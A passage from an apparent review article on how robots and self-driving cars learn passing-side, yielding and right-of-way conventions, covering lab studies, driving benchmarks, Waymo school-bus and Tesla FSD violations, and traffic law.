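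The experiment shows that a clear early signal can help even when it points to the unusual side. The convention could still be useful to a robot, though, because none of the five programs signalled the customary side every time. A robot that did might have beaten them all, since people would already have expected it to go that way.

The timing measure favours robots that move aside. It counts a conflict as settled once the robot and the person would pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres if both kept their current speed and direction. A robot can achieve that alone by stepping aside early, whether or not the person has understood it. How people walked is better evidence. They changed speed less abruptly with all three programs that signalled a side than with the one that didn't, but they didn't report being better able to tell where the robot was heading. They also rated the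 robot that picked sides at random no more competent than the one that gave no signal, and some complained that it didn't adapt to them.

Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They and the robot settled conflicts 2.35 seconds before closest approach when the robot reinforced the passing side that was emerging, compared with 0.81 seconds when it gave no signal. Early signals seem to help distracted people too, although this group's ratings of the programs didn't differ significantly.

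Real corridors are harder to navigate than these test conditions, in which the robot never exceeded 0.33 m/s, about a third of walking pace, and repeatedly met the same person with nobody else around. In a crowd, moving aside for one person can put a robot in another person's way.

### A vision-language model as a judge of etiquette

Some customs depend on what people are doing. For example, pedestrians avoid walking between a photographer and the person posing, and don't push through a queue. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to make such judgements. Their robot computes three to six collision-free paths and draws them on its camera image, and the model picks the one that best fits social conventions.

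Before building the system, the researchers tested whether a model's choices resemble people's. They showed 54 participants images with three or four possible paths and asked which one they would take while respecting social norms. They then gave a model each image 12 times. The model's top two choices matched the main human choices in most images. This test is easy to pass, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular one half the time when there are four paths and two-thirds of the time when there are three.

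The robot used a smaller model, which the researchers trained on 4,851 choices made by GPT-4o rather than by people. They tested the robot in four staged scenes: someone cleaning a glass wall from a ladder, two people talking as they walked, a photograph being taken and a queue at a vending machine. In three trials of each scene, the robot never entered the areas that the researchers had marked as off limits. Five other navigation systems each entered them in at least one scene. But the researchers had decided in advance what the right behaviour was, so the trials don't show whether the people the robot passed approved of it.

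The model is less suited to deciding who goes first. It receives only the current image, which doesn't show who reached a doorway first. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss the part of a long queue that is out of view. They prompted GPT-4o to make its choices by following "common social conventions that most people obey daily", without naming a country. That may be enough for a photograph or a queue, but the side on which people pass depends on where they are.

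### What changes from country to country

Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, collected recordings of pedestrians and robots at eight sites in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore. Overhead cameras at every site except the Spanish one recorded 43.5 hours of people walking. The researchers found every pair of moving pedestrians who came within 4 metres of each other, and noted their relative positions when they were closest.

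People in Germany and the United States strongly tended to pass on the right. People in Japan and Singapore tended to pass on the left, but less consistently, especially in narrow corridors. In all four countries, people preferred the side they drive on, but a robot couldn't infer from driving law alone how consistently pedestrians keep to that side.

The weaker pattern in Japan and Singapore may reflect crowding more than culture, since those sites were busier and people often followed each other closely. The measure also combines head-on encounters with overtaking, which hides part of the convention, because someone who keeps right and overtakes on the left has oncoming people on their left and slower walkers on their right. Seven of the eight sites were on university campuses and the other was in a science museum, so the recordings may not represent how people walk elsewhere in each country.

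Distances also varied, but less clearly by country. People left less room at their sides in corridors than in open spaces, a pattern a robot could learn anywhere. In open spaces, people kept a similar amount of room in front of them across sites.

*Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023), an earlier field study, compared pedestrians on campuses in the United States and Israel. The researchers' assistants walked straight at strangers and moved left or right about a metre before reaching them. In the United States, 46% of encounters led to a conflict, such as a bump or an abrupt swerve, when the assistant moved left, compared with 31% when the assistant moved right. In Israel, the researchers found no significant difference between the two sides and concluded that keeping right is not the default there.

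That conclusion needs more data. The American difference is only borderline significant, and with about 50 Israeli encounters for each side, an equally large difference in Israel could easily have gone undetected. The Israeli figures are also inconsistent. The same 100 encounters were 49% free of conflict when sorted by where the assistant was looking, but 18% when sorted by side.

The figures for actual bumps are consistent, with people bumping into each other in about 2% of the American encounters and 38% of the Israeli ones. When assistants looked the opposite way from where they were going, conflicts in the United States rose from 25% to 48%, and bumps in Israel rose from 23% to 54%. As in the hallway experiment, a clear signal of direction seems to matter at least as much as the choice of side.

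### Moving a robot to a new place

Much of what a robot learns in Michigan still applies in Tokyo, such as moving over early and leaving enough room. But if the robot keeps right among people who keep left, moving over early will signal the side they don't expect, and its predictions of where they will walk may also be wrong.

Marpally and colleagues tested how well such predictions transfer by training several models on older, mostly outdoor recordings and having them predict where people would be 4.8 seconds later. The newest model's average error was 0.41 metres on the older recordings and 1.06 metres for moving pedestrians in ACME, even though the score used only the closest of 20 guesses. Crowding and the layout of the sites probably account for some of the increase. Still, a one-metre error is half the width of the hallway in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, enough for a model to place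 a person on the wrong side.

One solution is to make the convention an adjustable setting. In *SoGuDiff*, Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a single planner with adjustable values for personal space, passing side, yielding and deference to groups. Engineers can set the passing side from −1 (left) to +1 (right) without retraining the planner. The researchers scored the robot's behavior from −1 (always passes on the left) to +1 (always passes on the right). In 500 simulated scenes, the robot scored −0.71 at the left setting and +0.76 at the right.

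However, the settings interfere with each other. With all four at their maximum, the score for the passing side fell from +0.76 to +0.41, meaning the robot kept right less reliably. The simulated pedestrians also didn't react to the robot, so the scores show that it follows its settings, but not that people find the robot easier to pass.

Someone still has to choose the setting, but a robot could do this itself by counting which side people take, as Vulcan did. If 69% of encounters follow the local custom, the majority among 17 independent encounters identifies the customary side 95% of the time. If only 55% follow it, as might happen in a crowded corridor, the robot needs about 270 encounters for the same accuracy. A weak custom is much harder to learn, but people also have less reason to expect a particular side, so the robot loses less by watching each person and signalling early.

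Yielding is harder for a robot to learn by counting examples, because it has to recognise who gave way and why. The robot's appearance may also change what people do. At three of the ACME sites, a person held the handle of a suitcase-shaped robot, and Marpally and colleagues note that pedestrians responded mainly to that person. A robot that learned from those recordings might wrongly predict that strangers will make room for it when it travels alone, as they would for a person.

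## Benchmarks that add written rules to learned drivers

Engineers can write down a convention such as yielding as a rule and let a self-driving car learn everything else. They can penalise violations while the car trains, grade its choices after it has learned by imitation, reject bad manoeuvres before the car carries them out, or replace the learned planner with a conventional one that uses learned perception. Studies published in 2026 tried all four methods.

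### A price on running a red light

The self-play cars in Tartu were not penalised for crossing stop lines, and they learned to ignore them. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) also trained cars by self-play without human driving data, but penalised them for running red lights and stop signs. Their simulator detects both violations by marking a region around each stop line and tracking when a car's outline enters and leaves it. A red-light violation occurs when a car's path crosses the line while the light is red, so a car can wait at the line and go on green without a penalty. At a stop sign, a car has to stay below a certain speed for a certain time before crossing.

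A car earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 5 for running a stop sign. For running a red light, it loses 3 points plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, or 4 points at 10 m/s. A collision at that speed loses it between 1 and 4 points, depending on a weight that varies from car to car, so the penalty for running a stop sign is larger than the penalty for the crash. Each tenth of a second of delay reduces the value of a future reward by 1%, so a three-second stop reduces the value of reaching a goal by about 0.26 points. The penalties are so much larger than this that they work almost like a hard constraint.

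The reward has no term for yielding to another car. Once a car has stopped for long enough at an all-way stop, it is penalized for going out of turn only if it crashes. The traffic lights in training also changed independently, so cars on crossing roads could have a green light at the same time. Although cars can still learn not to cross on red, they can't learn that a green light means the cross traffic will wait.

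The trained policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan, just above Gigaflow's 93.8, and 70.87 on InterPlan, where the next best planner in the comparison scored 63.66. Wu and colleagues credit the InterPlan result to practice with simulated construction zones, jaywalkers and similar hazards. They don't report how often the policy ran red lights or stop signs, and the nuPlan score doesn't account for red lights, so these results don't show what the penalties achieved.

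*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, measured the effect of a red-light penalty. The researchers trained two policies that could see traffic lights, and penalised only one of them for running a red. The share of scenes with a violation, counting only scenes where the recorded human driver had obeyed the light, was 3.88% without the penalty and 2.03% with it. The penalised policy's six nuPlan scores were also lower, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. The size of that drop is uncertain, because two policies trained with traffic-light information and no penalty differed by as much as 3.5 points on one of the same tests. But a team that wants a high nuPlan score has no reason to add the penalty, and the policy behind the report's main results was trained without it.

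Written rules can make a policy easier to move to another country. TerraZero's reward penalises a car for pointing away from its lane's direction of travel, which the map supplies. A policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. By contrast, the imitation-trained car that moved from Singapore to Boston kept left and hit an oncoming car. The realism score doesn't show whether TerraZero's cars also adapted to Singapore's priority rules.

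### Grading an imitator against the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, added rules after imitation. They first trained a model to copy the steering and throttle of a program that drove around the CARLA simulator. This was the policy that broke the safe-speed rule on icy roads. They then turned parts of Britain's Highway Code into three logical checks:

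- **Speed.** The program sets separate speed limits for the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. The car must stay below the lowest.
- **Following distance.** The program multiplies the normal stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. The car must keep at least that far back.
- **Priority.** The car must start slowing down in certain situations, such as when a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing or is crossing a road that the car is turning into.

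A second model processes each camera image and lists the facts used to check the rules, such as whether the road is wet. The driving policy then proposes four actions, and a program predicts how each would move the car over the next moment. Each rule that applies scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied, minus the squared difference between the proposed action and the demonstrating program's action. Training makes actions that score above the average of the four more likely.

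When all three rules apply, an action that satisfies them all scores 1.05 before the deduction for differing from the demonstration, and one that breaks only the rule about slowing for pedestrians scores 0.37. A throttle setting that differs from the demonstrated one by half the throttle's range lowers the score by 0.25. The policy therefore scores higher by slowing down, even if the demonstrator kept going.

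Overall compliance rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The largest change was in the pedestrian cases, where the imitation-trained policy never began the required braking and the best rule-trained policy always did. These cases made up at most about 5% of the test, because eliminating all their violations can't have raised overall compliance by more than the 4.7 points it gained. Compliance with the following-distance rule improved by only 2 to 4 percentage points, probably because the right distance keeps changing with what the car ahead does.

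Most of the improvement in the pedestrian result must have come from something in the second stage of training other than the pedestrian rule. In another experiment, the researchers retrained the policy without that rule in the reward, and it still broke the rule in only 6.1% of cases. When they kept the rule and removed the one about speed, the policy broke the pedestrian rule almost as often, in 5.4% of cases. The improvement may have come from the continued imitation, since the average throttle error also fell from 47% to 19%, which suggests that the policy still imitated poorly after the first stage.

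The test was also easy. It was offline, so the policy chose actions for recorded images, and those actions never affected the images that came next. The same checks were used to train the policy and to grade it. If the model that processes the images misses a pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply, so the car can't break it. And because the check only detects the start of braking, a car could pass the check and then speed up again in front of the pedestrian.

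The best policy was also more cautious than those from two other versions of the rule training. On straight roads it braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the others. An offline test can't measure how much longer its journeys would take.

### Thirty-four signs on the streets of Moscow

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planners obey traffic signs in simulated driving, where the car's actions affect what happens next. It has an automatic checker for each of 34 signs in the Russian traffic code and places the signs on maps of real Moscow roads. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. To test yielding, the simulator releases a line of cars on the main road just as the tested car approaches.

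| Planner type | Success, all signs | Success, priority signs | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight standard planners | 2.9–9.0% | 2.0–18.6% | 19.2–43.3% |
| One planner fine-tuned on rule-abiding drives | 72.3% | 57.2% | 12.0% |
| The eight standard planners with hand-coded constraints | 64.3–80.0% | 68.2–82.6% | 10.9–28.5% |

The standard planners did badly partly because they had no access to the rules. In tests of forbidden roads and turns, the shortest route was illegal, so a planner that couldn't use the sign was almost certain to fail. Their scores still show that a good result on another benchmark is little evidence that a planner obeys signs. In *CaRL* (2025), a policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.12 on nuPlan once its reward matched the benchmark's weights for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort. A version of the same planner came last on TrafficSignBench,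 at 2.9%.

For the bottom row, the researchers added constraints such as hard braking before a stop line. They then fine-tuned PlanT-2, a planner originally trained by imitation, on the constrained planners' successful drives, so it learned the rules by copying programs that obeyed them.

Most of PlanT-2's improvement comes from the signs. When the researchers left the signs in place but hid their meaning from the planner, success fell from 72.8% to 15.4% in a sample of 580 scenes, and compliance in the priority scenes fell from 71.4% to 18.5%. PlanT-2 had copied thousands of drives in which the right action depended on the sign. By contrast, hiding the lines made almost no difference to the cars that Sisask and colleagues trained by self-play.

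Hand-coding kept its advantage in priority tests, where PlanT-2 succeeded 82.6% of the time with hand-coded constraints and 57.2% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned planner followed the rules at crosswalks and roundabouts only about 81% of the time, and violations there made up over a third of its total. However, it was better at finding a legal route, succeeding in 58.4% of those tests, compared with 38.8% for the constrained version.

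The constraints also slowed the cars down, lowering the three learned planners' efficiency scores on the benchmark by 18% to 25%, although some of that drop comes from obeying speed limits. The share of cars that reached their destinations still rose by 8 to 15 percentage points. A rule can evidently help a car make progress by preventing crashes or leading it around a blocked road.

### Filters that stop the car

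Like a shield, a filter checks the learned planner's proposals while the car is driving, but usually without a shield's proof. The filter in *AutoAgent0* (2026) rejects a path if its combined score for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping to the lane and making progress is too low. If every path fails, the car falls back on a cautious default. On difficult routes in CARLA, the filter reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. It also lowered the share of routes completed successfully from 63.4% to 60.0%, because it can't supply a good path to replace one it rejects.

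A filter based on Mobileye's safe-distance rules reduced performance more. In a separate comparison on 160 routes, it lowered a planner's success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%. Five other ways of supervising the same planner also lowered its success rate. With one of them, the car braked for an obstacle and stayed stopped until time ran out.

*AutoAgent0* recovers the lost progress in two steps. First, extra detection tools check the filter's information about what is around the car, which raises success to 74.0% and lowers collisions to 0.050 per route. Then, when the filter has rejected every path, the language model Claude Opus 5 chooses a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle, and the filter checks that too. This raises success to 83.4%, but also raises collisions to 0.145 per route. The manoeuvre has to be chosen well, since picking one at random led to more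 collisions and slightly less success than using the cautious default. The model also takes seconds to choose, which is slow for a car at a junction.

Filters hinder progress less if they can also repair a path. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted a learned planner's paths to balance progress against conflicts with other vehicles, and kept a path down the middle of the lane as a backup. Across 220 CARLA routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and average route completion rose from 55.7% to 71.5%.

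These filters reduce collisions without considering whose turn it is, so they would let a car slip safely in front of someone with priority.

### Textbook planners on learned perception

The last option is to use learning only for perception. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested this with UniAD, a 2023 model that detects vehicles in camera images, forecasts their movements and plans a path. Look kept UniAD's perception and forecasts unchanged and replaced its learned planner with sixteen hand-written ones. Each combined a standard method for finding a path with a standard method for deciding how to drive along it, and none used a detailed map.

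He tested the sixteen planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as realistic images and inserts extra cars. Nine scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower, so a planner written by a person doesn't necessarily drive better. The best planner raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It first searches for a path the car can physically follow, then optimises the speed and steering.

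Its advantage depended on what the other car was doing:

| Inserted car | Learned planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Steering at the tested car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

The textbook planner treats most stationary cars as obstacles and plans a path around them. It hit the stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It also checks its path against the forecast position of each moving car, but when a car steered straight at it, the forecasts missed the turn, so the check didn't help. In these cases the textbook planner sometimes did worse than UniAD's because it set off more slowly and was still in the way when the other car arrived. It also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's perception often failed to detect the road the planner was supposed to take.

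Keeping the perception fixed shows which part of the system caused some of the crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so better planning could have prevented the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could have caused the crash.

The result shows that hand-written planners can beat an older learned one. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The result also provides little evidence about right-of-way. The scenarios with crossing cars are the closest to a test of it, but the gain there is uncertain, at 15.1 points with a standard error of 8.0. The planners have no priority rule. They look for the lowest-penalty movement that avoids the forecast positions of other cars, so they may go first whenever the forecast leaves enough room.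 HUGSIM's score doesn't penalise that, or even driving in the oncoming lane.

### Deciding whether a car yielded

Written rules helped most where a program could check a car against something fixed, such as a sign or a stop line. Yielding is harder to judge because it depends on what the other driver would otherwise have done. Suppose a robot pulls out of a side road and a driver on the main road slows from 15 to 13 m/s. She may have slowed because the robot took her right of way, or because of a bend ahead. A checker that counts any slowing as a violation would never let the robot join busy traffic, while one that counts only emergency braking would let it routinely take priority from anyone who brakes gently.

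Maierhofer and colleagues' formula for German intersections uses fixed thresholds to determine whether a robot has taken another driver's turn. If the driver brakes hard 20 metres away and reaches the crossing area just over a second after the robot enters it, the robot can pass the test even though it made her brake. Researchers could rerun the encounter in a simulator without the robot to measure how much time she lost, as the courtesy term in Sun and colleagues' planner does. They would still have to decide how much lost time counts as taking her turn, and the result would depend on how realistically the simulated driver behaves.

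TrafficSignBench avoids much of the problem by testing priority only where a sign establishes it. Smirnova and colleagues leave out rules that depend on context or have no sign, such as the German rule of yielding to the right at unmarked intersections. They also test mainly one rule at a time, but a driver turning at a junction may have to yield to both a pedestrian and an oncoming car.

Encoding can change even a written rule. The Virginia law that *NeuroSTAR* translated requires drivers to move to the nearest edge of the road for an emergency vehicle, but the formula accepts only the shoulder or the rightmost lane. It would therefore reject a driver who legally pulls over to the left edge of a one-way street with no shoulder.

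The opposite mistake, waiting when it is the car's turn to go, gets even less attention. It breaks none of the priority rules described here. The car may lose points for slow progress, but that score doesn't distinguish waiting for a gap from ignoring a driver who has stopped to let the car through. Google's engineers could program a car to inch forward at a four-way stop, but none of these studies measures whether a car does so at the right moment or recognises when another driver is doing it.

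## How automated vehicles handle right-of-way on public roads

On public roads, other people react to automated vehicles, and police, school districts and regulators record some of the vehicles' mistakes. These records seldom show how a car acquired a behaviour, because companies rarely publish what their engineers coded and what the software learned. Waymo has published research on combining imitation with reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show what runs in its taxis. Tesla has been a little more open about Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. In the 2024 release notes for version 12, it said that a single neural network trained on video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Even so, a violation on the road is evidence about the whole system, including its sensors and sometimes its remote staff.

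### Passing stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a stopped school bus on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026). The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. This is one of the easiest priority rules to state because nobody has to judge who arrived first.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the far side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) when it opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July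 and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This design did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

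The car had to stay stopped while the bus's arm was out, and it also had to avoid holding the bus up. The fix stops the car from putting the second requirement above the first. A rulebook like nuTonomy's would have made that ranking explicit. Waymo does not specify in its report whether the feature was a hand-coded rule or a term in a reward function, or whether the new prediction method was a trained network, though such methods often are. Either way, a change to the predictions made the car break a priority rule it had followed before, and engineers who tested the rule only with the old predictions would have missed the fault.

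Waymo's engineers identified the problem of its cars illegally passing school buses in October. The company installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout continued until 17 November.

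That can't explain the incidents that followed. Education Week describes how, on 19 December, a Waymo car in Austin moved through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a bus with its stop arm out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes another case in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided Austin street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended.

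This fault differed from the one in the recall. The car waited correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer, and ranking its requirements differently would not have helped. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped. A robot that copied the traffic around it, as Landolfi and Dragan proposed, might well have passed the bus without asking a person for help.

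In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria the car or a remote assistant uses to decide whether to pass a stopped bus, and whether the company believed its approach complied with every applicable law. NHTSA also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let investigators calculate a failure rate from a list of violations.

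Violations continued after January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported one in Austin on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether a completed recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the Austin district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing the street.

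NHTSA's main reason for the query is that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the filing, reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that the company has received no citations since March.

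The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it seems, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year, with perhaps 35 weeks of school. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 21 in the second, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three-quarters, from 2.2 to 0.6. If there were 78 in the second period, the rate would not have fallen. The size of the fleet matters too. The later incidents show that Waymo had not eliminated the behaviour, but given the January case, they may not all have had the same cause.

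### Blocking ambulances

Emergency vehicles create the opposite problem, because a stopped car can block them. On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this "a functional insufficiency" and told companies to focus on fixing it. NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of the month to seek solutions.

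The letter named no companies and described no specific incident, so it offers no basis for comparing designs with each other or with human drivers. Texas media had reported one case in late May, when a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building.

Clearing a path for an emergency vehicle is harder than stopping for a bus. The car has to detect the siren or lights, work out where the emergency vehicle is heading, and find somewhere to move to, which may mean crossing a line or entering a junction on red. This duty also conflicts with the school-bus rule. Waymo's cars passed school buses because they moved out of the way too readily, but a car that doesn't move readily enough will block an ambulance, so engineers who adjust one behaviour need to retest the other.

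### Rolling stops by design

The feature behind Tesla's 2022 recall is the clearest case of a company programming an informal convention that breaks the law. From October 2020, test versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software let a car roll through an all-way stop. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the car had to be approaching below 5.6 mph, every road into the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had to have good visibility and detect no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise it made a full stop.

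These conditions describe how many people treat stop signs on quiet streets, and rolling through an empty junction may well be the convention. The drivers whom Maierhofer and colleagues studied at German intersections often rolled through too. The feature also took nobody's turn, as long as its sensors had not missed anyone. NHTSA nevertheless enforced the written rule, holding that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update, though it knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

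Tesla could quickly stop its cars from rolling through stop signs because the behaviour was a distinct feature with its own speed limit. A network trained on human driving may learn the same habit without having a separate feature that engineers can disable. They then have to select recordings of full stops, penalise rolling during training or override the network at stop signs. Tesla has not published enough about its current software to show which of these methods it uses.

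### Tesla's current inquiry

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the document opening the inquiry, counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that caused 23 injuries, and estimates that 2.9 million vehicles have the software. The two most common types of violation were running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, the car ran a red light and collided with other vehicles in the intersection. In at least some incidents, the car appeared to stop completely before driving through the red light.

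Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. The repetition suggests that something about the layout or the lights caused the software to fail. A fix for Joppa may therefore not prevent failures at other intersections with a similar layout.

NHTSA's count of potential violations in the inquiry later rose to more than 80, according to EVMagz. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla that it would assess whether FSD can accurately detect and appropriately respond to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February. In January, Tesla's staff still had 8,313 records to read by hand, because searches for words that might describe a violation also returned many unrelated records.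 Electrek reported in March that the inquiry was still running, alongside one into crashes in poor visibility and another into how Tesla reports crashes. By October, NHTSA was also reviewing a petition about Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 robotaxis, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

These counts don't give a violation rate, because NHTSA's opening document gives the number of vehicles but not the miles they drove with FSD engaged. The document also relies on complaints, media reports and mandatory crash reports, which leave out violations that nobody reported. A driver must supervise FSD at all times, so drivers will have prevented some violations by braking. The driver also remains legally responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA is therefore asking whether the software acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no time to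 intervene.

Secrecy makes individual crashes hard to interpret as well. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed Stephen Field, the 82-year-old driver of a car that was turning left. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a partly redacted report in which Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged. Tesla sells both FSD and a simpler system, Autopilot. Without knowing which system and version was running, outsiders can't tell whether a learned policy misjudged the stop sign or the driver was relying on software not designed to handle stop signs.

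### What the law requires

In the United States, states write traffic law, while NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and can require a recall for a safety defect. A traffic violation becomes a federal matter when it indicates such a defect, as it did with the school buses. Texas requires a driverless car to be capable of obeying the state's traffic laws, and a 2017 statute treats the owner of the driving system as its operator for that purpose. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

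Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally". It travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act also requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

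The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since 2022 lets an automated system meet that requirement if it complies with technical regulations and with national law on how it may operate. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. The regulation applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic, so these systems seldom have to work out who goes first at a junction.

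None of these laws excuses a car for breaking a rule that the drivers around it habitually break, such as by rolling through stop signs. They differ in how well they suit a learned policy. Nobody can prove that such a policy will never commit an infraction, so its makers can only hope to meet a flat duty to comply. Testers can estimate the risk of an infraction, as the British standard requires. Regulators would still have to decide whether to limit that risk for all infractions together or for each rule. A car that obeys every speed limit but illegally passes one school bus in ten might meet a combined limit, even though it should fail a limit specific to school buses.

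### Crash rates at intersections

The most detailed crash rates come from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025 with a benchmark built from crash records for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of intersection crashes with other vehicles was 96% lower than the benchmark for crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for crashes in which an airbag inflated. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest total reduction of any crash type.

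The result is strong evidence of safety, even though the researchers work for Waymo. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo did not improve them by blaming other drivers, and even the low end of the interval is a large reduction. But the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier standard to meet than the British Act's careful and competent driver.

The result is weaker evidence about right-of-way. An injury crash at an intersection usually requires one driver to go out of turn and the other to fail to avoid them. A car can prevent such crashes by knowing whose turn it is, but it can also do so without that knowledge, by watching every approaching vehicle and braking early for any that might not stop. A car that waited far too long at every intersection could also have an excellent crash record, because crash rates don't measure the delay it causes.

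BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports later figures that cover more driving. Waymo claims 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but the article gives no separate rate for intersections.

Tesla's published figures do not allow the same comparison. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives a count but no mileage, and the cars had human safety monitors when the service began. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, complained to NHTSA that the data behind Tesla's safety claims for FSD were weak and misleading.

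### Few crashes and a broken rule

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The cars could have this safety record and still commit the violations, because most violations of a priority rule injure nobody.

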